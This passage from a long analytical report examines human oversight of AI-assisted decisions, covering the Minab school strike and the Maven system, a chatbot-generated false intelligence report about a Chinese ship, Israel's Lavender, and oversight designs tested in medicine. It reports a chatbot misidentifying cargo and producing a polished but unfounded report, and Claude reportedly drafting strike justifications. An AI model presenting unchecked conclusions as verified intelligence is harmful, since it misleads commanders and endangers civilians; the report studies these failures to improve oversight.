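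The lawyers' review depends heavily on the vetting. Suppose the record lists a building as a naval store, but it has since become a clinic. The lawyer asks whether a naval store is a legitimate target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. She may answer both correctly and still clear an attack on a clinic, because she applies the law to the facts in the record and seldom has the means to look for others.

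Norms of command also affect how well the checks work. Staff officers are expected to voice doubts, but doing so can be awkward. An officer who removes a target the day before an operation has to explain the gap to superiors, while one who passes on a target that others have approved has nothing to explain. Human Rights Watch's *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran* (2026) argues that leaders' remarks, such as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public dismissal of "stupid rules of engagement", shape what military lawyers, analysts and commanders think their superiors expect. It would be hard to prove that effect on any particular decision.

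Responsibility, by contrast, is clear in principle. Karen Gibson, a retired general who once directed intelligence at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told a panel in 2026 that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", Military Times reported. Commanders have more control than the safety driver in Uber's test car had, since they can order another check or remove a target from the list, but they have less control over a timetable that political leaders set.

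### Human judgment in American policy and the Red Cross position

The best-known American policy on machines and the use of force is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. American diplomats have called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

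The directive barely addresses decision support. A cruise missile flies to coordinates that people chose, so a strike based on a false record can fully comply with the directive. Targeting doctrine and the law of armed conflict govern the accuracy of the record.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 left the directive in place but put much more emphasis on speed. The accompanying memo told the department to become "AI-first", according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. It also ordered the department to put American AI models "directly in the hands" of three million civilian and military personnel, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. These aims do not contradict the directive, but they make it more likely that staff will receive tools before anyone has agreed how to check the results.

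In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called on states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. On decision support, the ICRC holds that legal duties fall on people, so a commander may use a machine's output but must still make the legal judgement. It accepts that such tools could help commanders protect civilians by giving them better information, but worries that the pace of machine-assisted operations may leave people too little time to think.

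American officials could answer that a commander facing an incoming attack also has little time, and that a faster staff might use that time better. That argument is convincing for air defence, but much less so for buildings on a list that analysts have kept for years.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By late September the Pentagon had not released its inquiry. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The main articles, as carried by the Los Angeles Times, are *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (June 2026) and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026).

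The reported death tolls differ. The September article gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and the June article nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and ProPublica reported more than 165, citing Iranian health officials.

The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows bright walls, a soccer pitch and play markings, according to the September Los Angeles Times article. The school had its own website.

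The Guard's navy still used some buildings in the surrounding block, and these were lawful targets, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. But a UN fact-finding mission found that the school itself was the intended point of impact. If so, the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, and the planners were wrong about what it was.

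The UN mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report, and an administration official said that the United States does not target civilians. President Trump said in July that it might never be possible for anyone to say what happened.

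Duke University's *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026) defends the length of the Pentagon's inquiry. American forces hit more than 13,660 targets in the war, and the investigating general came from outside Centcom to make the inquiry more independent. But officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months.

### One wrong record and several reviewers

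An American analyst had noticed the changes at the site by 2019. According to the June Los Angeles Times article, the analyst noted them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but none corrected the database. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images.

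The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often has to be updated by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB's "long-standing deficiencies". The replacement for MIDB is years behind schedule. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists, which protect places such as schools and hospitals, so an outdated entry can mislead both the staff who propose a target and the staff who check whether it is protected.

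Updating target records is slow. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old targets there, and the most important ones took more than a year. Before the war with Iran, planners had to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalise them.

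Any of the checks in the targeting process might have exposed the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual practice for targets that planners select in advance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds detail on the vetting.

| Check | Question | What the reporting describes at Minab |
|---|---|---|
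| Imagery review | Has the site changed? | An analyst noted changes in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting database |
| Vetting | Is the intelligence accurate? | Doctrine makes this step optional. Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it began the formal vetting process |
| Recheck 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Does anything look wrong? | Reviewers who notice an anomaly can request a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did |
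| Legal review | Is the target, as described, lawful? | Military experts said that a target identified as a school would have come off the list |
| Civilian-harm review | Who lives, works or studies there? | Nobody from the civilian-harm team examined the site |

According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings, confidence in the military classification stayed high as the target passed from one group of reviewers to the next. Reviewers who all start from the same record are likely to make the same mistake, so adding another reviewer helps much less than it seems if that person also sees the old image.

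A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" for a commander to skip vetting before the opening day of a campaign. Even if that is the professional norm, a staff under severe time pressure is more likely to drop a step that only custom requires, so making vetting optional in the formal rule creates a risk that may not show in ordinary times.

Civilian-harm reviews were also not mandatory, but they had become routine after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. The Pentagon had built up teams to map where civilians were and suggest safer ways of attacking. Under Hegseth it cut those teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Officials involved in the inquiry said that Centcom had also decided not to involve the team in planning and operations, so the cuts were only part of the reason nobody reviewed the site.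 They did not know whether a review would have raised doubts. A reviewer mapping the local population would at least have had to look for schools, whereas an analyst confirming a military target looks for signs of the military.

Lawfare, a site on national security law, describes an argument that the duty to verify a target can extend up the chain of command beyond the officer who approves the strike, because a senior commander can take precautions that a junior one cannot. Only people well above the targeting staff could have restored the civilian-harm team, connected the databases or allowed another week of preparation.

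### The disputed role of Maven

Centcom's planners used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images and intelligence reports. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. Military Times reported that it also contained Claude, Anthropic's language model, which ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an Army corps using Maven matched the efficiency of a targeting cell of roughly 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

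People disagree about how much Maven contributed to the strike. Former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that people were to blame. They said the compound was on a list that officials had compiled over decades, analysts had failed to notice or record the changes, and AI was used mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that software might have caught the error, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the strike looked like a problem with the coordinates, not AI, though he had no inside knowledge.

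The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September described a larger role for Maven. The site's uncorrected classification went into the system along with other potential targets, and the site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, and Maven did much of that work in several minutes. The officials also said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain why.

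Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from the contract.

These accounts are compatible. People created the false record, and several years of unhurried human review failed to correct it, so the manual process was already failing before the software was involved. But the software quickly moved the record into a list of recommended targets, and some staff thought it was checking things that it was not. Their mistake is a form of automation bias. Nurses would make the same mistake if a sepsis model never received a patient's blood results and they assumed that no alert meant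 the results were normal.

The role of the language model is less clear. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. In March Centcom declined to comment on whether AI had a role in the school strike, citing the investigation. If Claude drafted a legal justification for attacking this site, the draft would have repeated the record's description, giving a lawyer a more polished document but no additional evidence about the building.

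Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. This is a sensible change, since the older version did not do what some staff assumed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but one unnamed person's remark is not enough to establish how many errors they miss. Staff who come to expect the check may also look less carefully themselves. The Pentagon has made Maven an official programme and is pressing all the services to adopt it, according to a Reuters report cited by Military Times.

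Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects in images correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. These figures predate recent improvements in AI, and they have little bearing on Minab, where the coordinates came from an existing list. They matter more when software detects something that no person has examined.

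### A chatbot's conclusion in the form of an intelligence report

At Minab the wrong information was old and came from people, but in another incident during the same war a chatbot produced the false information. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report claimed it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The story relies on four anonymous sources. Centcom did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

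Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined it with open sources and secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. They called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

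The report's format mattered because American intelligence standards expect analysts to describe the quality of their sources, state how uncertain they are, and separate what they know from what they infer. A reader who sees the usual format reasonably assumes that an analyst has done this work. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the report looked like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. Before language models, writing a convincing report took some effort, and careless analysts often left signs of carelessness. A chatbot can reproduce the format without doing any of the checking. Judge Wingate's faulty order similarly looked like a court's reasoning but cited declarations that nobody had made.

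The claim should also have prompted suspicion because most alerts about something rare are false, as with sepsis. Suppose, hypothetically, one cargo ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot catches every such ship but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Only about one flag in 11 would be right. An analyst who receives a dramatic answer from a tool like this should assume it is probably wrong until there is separate evidence, such as a shipping document or a second intercept.

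Human review did stop the boarding, but only at the last moment, and in a case where the decision could wait. One of CNN's sources said that other AI errors had occurred, and officials said that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations. Units use different tools under different instructions. Several veteran intelligence officials said that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts used to the tools might trust them too readily.

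Labelling reports that used AI would be an easy first step. If the report had stated that a chatbot had identified the cargo, an officer could have asked for the manifest before anyone launched an aircraft. But if analysts also used AI for spelling and layout, they would probably soon label every document, and the labels would lose their value. It would be more useful to mark which judgements came from a model and what evidence a person checked for each.

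### Lavender and the Israeli army's reply

Planners in both American cases dealt with places and objects, whereas Israeli officers have described using machine advice to select people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. He relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

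According to the officers, Lavender rated people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and at one point it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians. Early in the war, the army checked a random sample of several hundred, found the system about 90% accurate, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining why it had chosen each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. That check could catch a woman marked in error, but not a man who merely shared a name or phone with a militant.

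The officers also said that the army had permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If so, people set a limit that made each error much more harmful, and a more accurate system would not have changed that limit.

The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and the army's directives.

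The army's reply about independent examination describes what its rules require, and the officers described what they did, so both could be accurate on that point. But they contradict each other on whether Lavender rated people. No independent body has published an examination of the system or its logs. Logs showing when officers opened each file, what evidence they viewed and how often they rejected a name would be far better evidence than either account.

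Even the reported 90% should be treated with caution, because the army could only compare the system's answers with what its intelligence already held about the people in the sample. If that intelligence had wrongly listed someone as a militant and the system agreed, the answer would have counted as correct.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

The Pentagon was testing machine advice in war years before the strike on Minab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle near the raid that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then ordered an attack on it. Two men died. Their friend Barakat, who survived but lost an arm, told the American broadcaster NPR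 that all three were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat, which the image alone could not establish. Better detection gives commanders more objects to identify, and in a raid they may have only seconds to do it.

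Shabibi's main analysis concerns Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at a base used by American special forces. He reports that civilian harm increased after the system arrived and that there is no evidence it reduced this harm. Manson quotes the official who led Maven's integration as calling Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan at the time.

The finding that harm rose is weak evidence that Maven caused the rise. The military keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted, so Shabibi could not compare strikes made with and without it. President Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, and US Africa Command reported 35 strikes that year and 63 in 2019. More strikes under looser rules could have increased civilian deaths even without Maven.

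The analysis is more useful as a reply to supporters of military AI, who often argue that it will make strikes more precise. The Somali campaign offered an early chance to show this. Civilian deaths per strike would be a fairer measure than the total, but would still be hard to compare if commanders began attacking different kinds of targets. The Pentagon has the records needed for a proper comparison.

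### Experiments on AI advice in military decisions

Researchers cannot randomly assign real strikes, so most direct evidence about how people use military AI comes from simulated tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries for an identification task set in a national security context. Participants could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

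People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew a great deal. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and the description of the adviser also made a difference. If the same pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could do harm by giving officers enough familiarity to trust a system but not enough to recognise where it fails.

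The study's participants were members of the public, with no commander waiting for an answer, no career at stake and no training in identifying targets. An officer's training might reduce automation bias, but the pressure of an operation might increase it. The study is therefore better evidence about how beliefs about AI affect reliance than about how often trained targeting staff would accept a wrong recommendation.

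In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained their crews to trust the software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's approach with the Navy's use of its Aegis air defence system, which leaves more of the decision to the crew. Both services faced fast-moving threats with broadly similar technology, so the comparison suggests that training and doctrine influence how much people defer to a machine.

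An Aegis crew made the opposite mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack. In the earlier formula, the Patriot crews had a low b and the Vincennes crew had a low a. Training that only taught crews to be sceptical of the system would have made the Vincennes crew's mistake more likely.

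The software has done better in planning exercises. The US Air Force has run a series of experiments in which AI tools and human teams prepared courses of action for the same battle problems. It reported that in one of them the best software produced valid plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people working without it, who also took much longer. The Air Force sponsored the tools and ran the tests itself, and the 97% figure is for the best system rather than a typical one. The evaluators also knew the facts of each scenario because they had written them. A planner using the same software in the days before the attack on Iran would have received a valid plan for striking a naval facility at Minab, because the software's data identified the site as one.

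## Ways to keep the decision with a person, and how well they work

A rule that a person must decide can mean different things in practice. A Copenhagen dispatcher may glance at an alert and carry on, while an insurance doctor signs a denial that software has prepared. The arrangements below differ in what the person sees and what they must do before anything happens. Institutions often combine them.

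| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Optional advice | A score or alert alongside the case | Nothing, since they may ignore it |
| Sign-off | A finished recommendation or draft order | Approve it before it takes effect |
| Reasons for deviation | A recommendation that stands by default | Write a reason for departing from it |
| One-way override | A rating they can change in only one direction | Accept it or move it that way |
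| Judging first | The case alone, then the advice | Record a view, then keep or change it |
| Team review | The case and colleagues' opinions | Help reach a decision for which a named person answers |
| Action within limits | Logs, and the cases the system passes on | Set the limits, watch, and step in when needed |

### Advice that a person may ignore

Optional advice is the easiest arrangement to introduce because nobody has to change how they work. For the same reason, it may have no effect, as with the sentencing tool that Pennsylvania's judges called useless.

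Being free to ignore advice gives people only limited protection when the advice is bad. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites a study of London police officers who used live facial recognition. The officers did not have to accept the system's matches, but they judged them to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

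Advice can also change what people think about. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk assessment. A judge may therefore reject the score and still focus mostly on danger during the hearing, even though the law also requires judges to consider other things.

### Sign-off and the time it takes

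Under sign-off, a recommendation has no effect until a person records their approval. Doctors' organisations favour this for insurance decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA) has adopted a policy opposing insurers using AI in place of physician review when they decide what to cover, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*.

Sign-off fails when people approve recommendations they have not examined, often because they lack the time. Suppose 20 reviewers have ten hours each to check 1,000 recommendations, which allows 12 minutes per case in total. If every case passes through four stages of review, each stage gets 3 minutes. If finding and reading the original records takes eight minutes, one reviewer with 12 minutes can do it but none of four reviewers with 3 minutes each can, so a case with four signatures may have been checked less thoroughly than a case with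 one.

Faster software leaves reviewers even less time. If it produces 2,000 recommendations in the same period, they have 6 minutes per case, or 90 seconds per stage. An institution that measures only how many recommendations it processes will record the change as an improvement.

Reviewers can divide their time unevenly instead. Spending five minutes on each of the 1,000 cases uses 5,000 of the 12,000 minutes and leaves 70 minutes for each of the 100 most doubtful. This works only if the quick look identifies the right 100, and a recommendation based on an outdated record may not look doubtful. Reviewers can also spend more time on cases where a mistake would do more harm. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight matters most before an irreversible or high-consequence action, and that a nominal review at the end is a poor substitute.

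A polished draft is also easier to approve, as with the false report about the Chinese ship. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer quoted in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), said that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

### Written reasons for every deviation

Some institutions let people depart from a recommendation only if they write down why. Green's examples include Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who override a risk tool that helps decide which reports of child neglect to investigate must justify the override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green lists this requirement among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

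People can avoid writing a reason by agreeing with the tool, which weakens this requirement. If a reviewer has 12 minutes per case and a written reason takes four, agreeing saves a third of that time. In the earlier formula, this raises *a*, the share of correct advice that people accept, and lowers *b*, the share of wrong advice that they resist. An institution might welcome the change if its tool is much more accurate than its staff, but the requirement will also hide the tool's mistakes. If the institution asks for only a brief reason, as Kentucky did with its judges, people soon learn which few words are enough.

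Asking reviewers to explain a random sample of their agreements, as well as their disagreements, would reduce the incentive to agree just to avoid writing. If they had to explain one agreement in ten, the institution would also learn whether they had grounds for accepting the advice. The extra work would be small, since 900 agreements would produce 90 short notes.

### Overrides in one direction

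Spain's police may raise the risk level that the VioGén software assigns to a woman who reports violence, but may not lower it. Several US states similarly let health insurers' software approve care but not deny it without a physician. Such rules make sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, because they leave people free to correct the worse one.

If officers can raise a tool's risk rating but not lower it, they cannot correct ratings that are too high. Suppose a tool rates 200 of 1,000 women as high risk, and 150 of them are in no real danger. If officers move 5% of the remaining 800 to the high-risk list, the list grows to 240 and the 150 stay on it. Each woman on the list then gets a smaller share of the patrols. Officers might also get round the rule, since they fill in the questionnaire themselves and could choose answers that produce the rating they want.

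The choice of direction should also depend on which way people tend to err. According to the research Green reviews, judges in several US jurisdictions often override recommendations for release and detain defendants instead. A rule that allowed only overrides towards release would prevent these detentions, including the needless ones. It would also stop a judge from detaining a defendant who had just threatened a witness in the courtroom, the kind of fact no score includes. Courts would probably need an exception for such cases, and would then have to keep judges from extending it to others.

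### Judging first and seeing the advice second

A person can also record a view of the case before seeing the advice, then decide whether to change it. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) calls this a sequential workflow, as opposed to a concurrent one, where the advice is available from the start. Deciding first is meant to prevent anchoring, in which an initial suggestion influences later judgement. Other designs that force reflection make people wait for the advice or ask for it.

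*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested forced reflection on 199 people recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI system gave the right advice for 75% of the meals. The table shows how often people picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two rows.

| | No AI | Advice with an explanation | Advice with forced reflection |
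|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forced reflection reduced the share of people who followed its advice from 64% to 48%. People who were made to reflect still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. They also seem to have rejected slightly more good advice, which would explain why accuracy over all the meals barely changed. In the formula, forced reflection raised *b* and probably lowered *a*. It is therefore most useful where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

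One of the designs made people wait 30 seconds for the advice, which adds more than eight hours over 1,000 cases. The wait is only 4% of a 12-minute review, but a sixth of a 3-minute one. In Copenhagen, where the alert typically appeared 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest, a 30-second wait would have erased that lead. Having people decide before they see the advice usually takes longer than making them wait, because they have to work through every case unaided. A hospital that bought a tool to save time would lose much of that benefit.

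People also dislike being slowed down. Participants found the forced-reflection designs more complex than ordinary advice, and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that the most effective designs got the lowest ratings. A hospital that chose by staff preference could easily end up with the version that protects patients least. Forced reflection also helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, it raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% on meals where the machine's advice was wrong. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which chance could explain.

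The evidence for having people judge before they see the AI's advice is less clear in medicine than in choosing ingredients online. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen tested the order of advice with 70 clinicians. One group gave the whole case to a language model first and built their answers with its help. The other group first worked alone with ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their own answers into the system and had to revise or keep them. Accuracy was 85% when the AI came first, 82% when the clinician came first, and 75% with reference sources alone. Both orders helped, but judging first had no visible advantage. According to *AI Consilium*, working with the AI was also not clearly better than the AI alone.

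Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that diagnoses improved substantially whether doctors received the advice during their reasoning or after it, although some gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, suggests that AI findings may help most when they interrupt people's thinking as little as possible. This conflicts with the reasoning behind forced reflection, which is meant to work by interrupting people's thinking.

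When the clinician judges first, that judgment can also bias the model's advice. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the system received the clinician's answers along with the case, and *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the risk of doing this. A model that has read the clinician's opinion may repeat any mistake in it. It is safer for the model to write its assessment before it receives the clinician's, and for the software to keep both.

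*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises a more basic objection, that forced reflection still centers on the machine's recommendation. People think harder about that one option but get little help with the others. A doctor who suspects a different illness would get more from evidence for and against each possibility. Even so, having people judge first gives an institution a record of their unaided views, which it needs to estimate *a* and *b*.

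### Review by a team

Much review in hospitals is collective. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in England and Wales. Each admitted patient has a named responsible consultant, but specialists from several disciplines may discuss the treatment, and each keeps some liability for their own part. Senior doctors also question juniors closely about their reasoning. Morgan and colleagues point out that proposals to keep a "human in the loop" usually imagine one person, and so overlook these existing checks.

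Hierarchy can cause teams to fail, as in antibiotic prescribing. Junior members may withhold even facts from senior ones, and questioning meant to test junior doctors does not encourage them to question their seniors. If the consultant accepts the machine's advice early in a meeting, the others may treat the matter as settled.

They can also fail because the members share a source of error. Suppose each of four reviewers misses an error 30% of the time. If they check independently, all four miss it in 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of cases. If they all rely on the same wrong record, as the reviewers did before the strike on Minab, all four miss it in about 30% of cases. The middle column of the table shows the case where a shared record accounts for a third of each reviewer's misses and the rest are independent.

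| Number of reviewers | All errors independent | A third of misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10% | 30% |

In the mixed case, adding reviewers cannot bring the figure below 10%. Giving one reviewer a different source of information would do more than adding a fifth reviewer who reads the same file. The team could also ask members to write down their views before they meet, which would at least stop the most senior member's opinion from becoming another shared source of error.

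### Action by the system within set limits

In the last arrangement, a person sets the limits and the system acts within them without approval for each action. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each action beforehand, from a human on the loop, who lets the system act independently but supervises it and steps in if needed.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) proposes a five-level gradient for clinical systems. The table's examples are invented and concern a patient whose blood potassium is falling.

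| Level | Liu and Liu's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system displays the falling level |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a dose of potassium |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order, and a doctor authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It places the order itself if the level and the patient's kidney function are within set limits |
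| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's potassium for days and changes its own plan |

Advice becomes delegated action between A2 and A3, where the system no longer needs a person to authorise each case at the time. Liu and Liu also mark an earlier boundary between A1 and A2, where the system starts preparing actions that are ready to carry out. This earlier boundary matters because a doctor can accept a prepared order with one click but may have to write another to refuse it.

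The level applies to a task in a particular workflow, so the same software could be at A1 for antibiotics and at A3 for repeat blood tests. Liu and Liu require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. By that standard, a doctor who approves 50 prepared orders at once without reading them has not properly authorised any of them, and the hospital has in effect delegated those decisions to the software, even if it labels the task A2.

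Liu and Liu suggest controlling delegation by giving each system a written scope of practice, which lists what it may do and under what conditions, and a safety case, which ties its authority to evidence from where it is used. The hospital would reduce or suspend that authority when the conditions no longer hold. Nobody has yet tested the gradient independently. Liu and Liu applied it to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, but say this does not establish that delegated action is safe. Researchers still need to find out whether different people would assign a system to the same level, how much work the controls create, and whether they improve care. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also puts the change from advice to delegated execution at its Level 3, but it has not been validated empirically either.

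On October 13, 2026, the American Medical Association released a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, a system must be backed by evidence before it is given clinical authority, and must perform well to keep it. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes that systems used in kidney care do low-risk work alone, such as spotting missing tests. Other actions would need a clinician's confirmation or go straight to a person. In Utah, AI already renews prescriptions autonomously under a programme that the newsletter Dose of AI describes as the first in the United States and under scrutiny from state and federal officials.

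Delegation can fail even when the system stays within its limits. The potassium system might place an order that would be correct for the measured level, except that a nurse gave a dose ten minutes earlier and has not yet recorded it. Nobody reviews that order, so the mistake may be noticed only if the patient is harmed. Checking a sample afterwards helps less than it seems. Suppose the system handles 900 cases a month on its own and gets 1% of them wrong. If a pharmacist audits 5% of the cases, the audit has a 63% chance of missing all nine mistakes.

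### Green's argument against human-oversight policies

Green doubts that any arrangement for checking individual decisions deserves the trust lawmakers place in it. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

1. Governments justify using algorithms in important decisions by requiring a person to oversee them.
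2. Oversight protects the public only if the overseers can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. Research shows that people cannot do this reliably, even with training or explanations.
4. The requirement therefore leaves most of the harm from a flawed tool in place.
5. It nevertheless reassures lawmakers and the public, and moves the blame for failures to front-line staff.
6. So oversight policies legitimise tools that officials should have improved or rejected.

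Good evidence supports the claim about blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The two state courts in Green's survey that approved risk scores at sentencing, in Indiana and Wisconsin, also relied on the judge's discretion to make the scores acceptable.

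Green's argument depends mostly on the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, which is too strong. In all seven of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, clinicians accepted right advice more often than wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. About a tenth of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study improved on the algorithm. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, where staff corrected many of the tool's errors. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that most people in most current arrangements do not oversee algorithms reliably.

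Green also thinks the task is close to impossible, because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check it. But, as the formula showed, a checker can improve on a model that is more accurate overall. A nurse who predicts sepsis less accurately than a model may still know that a blood sample came from the wrong patient.

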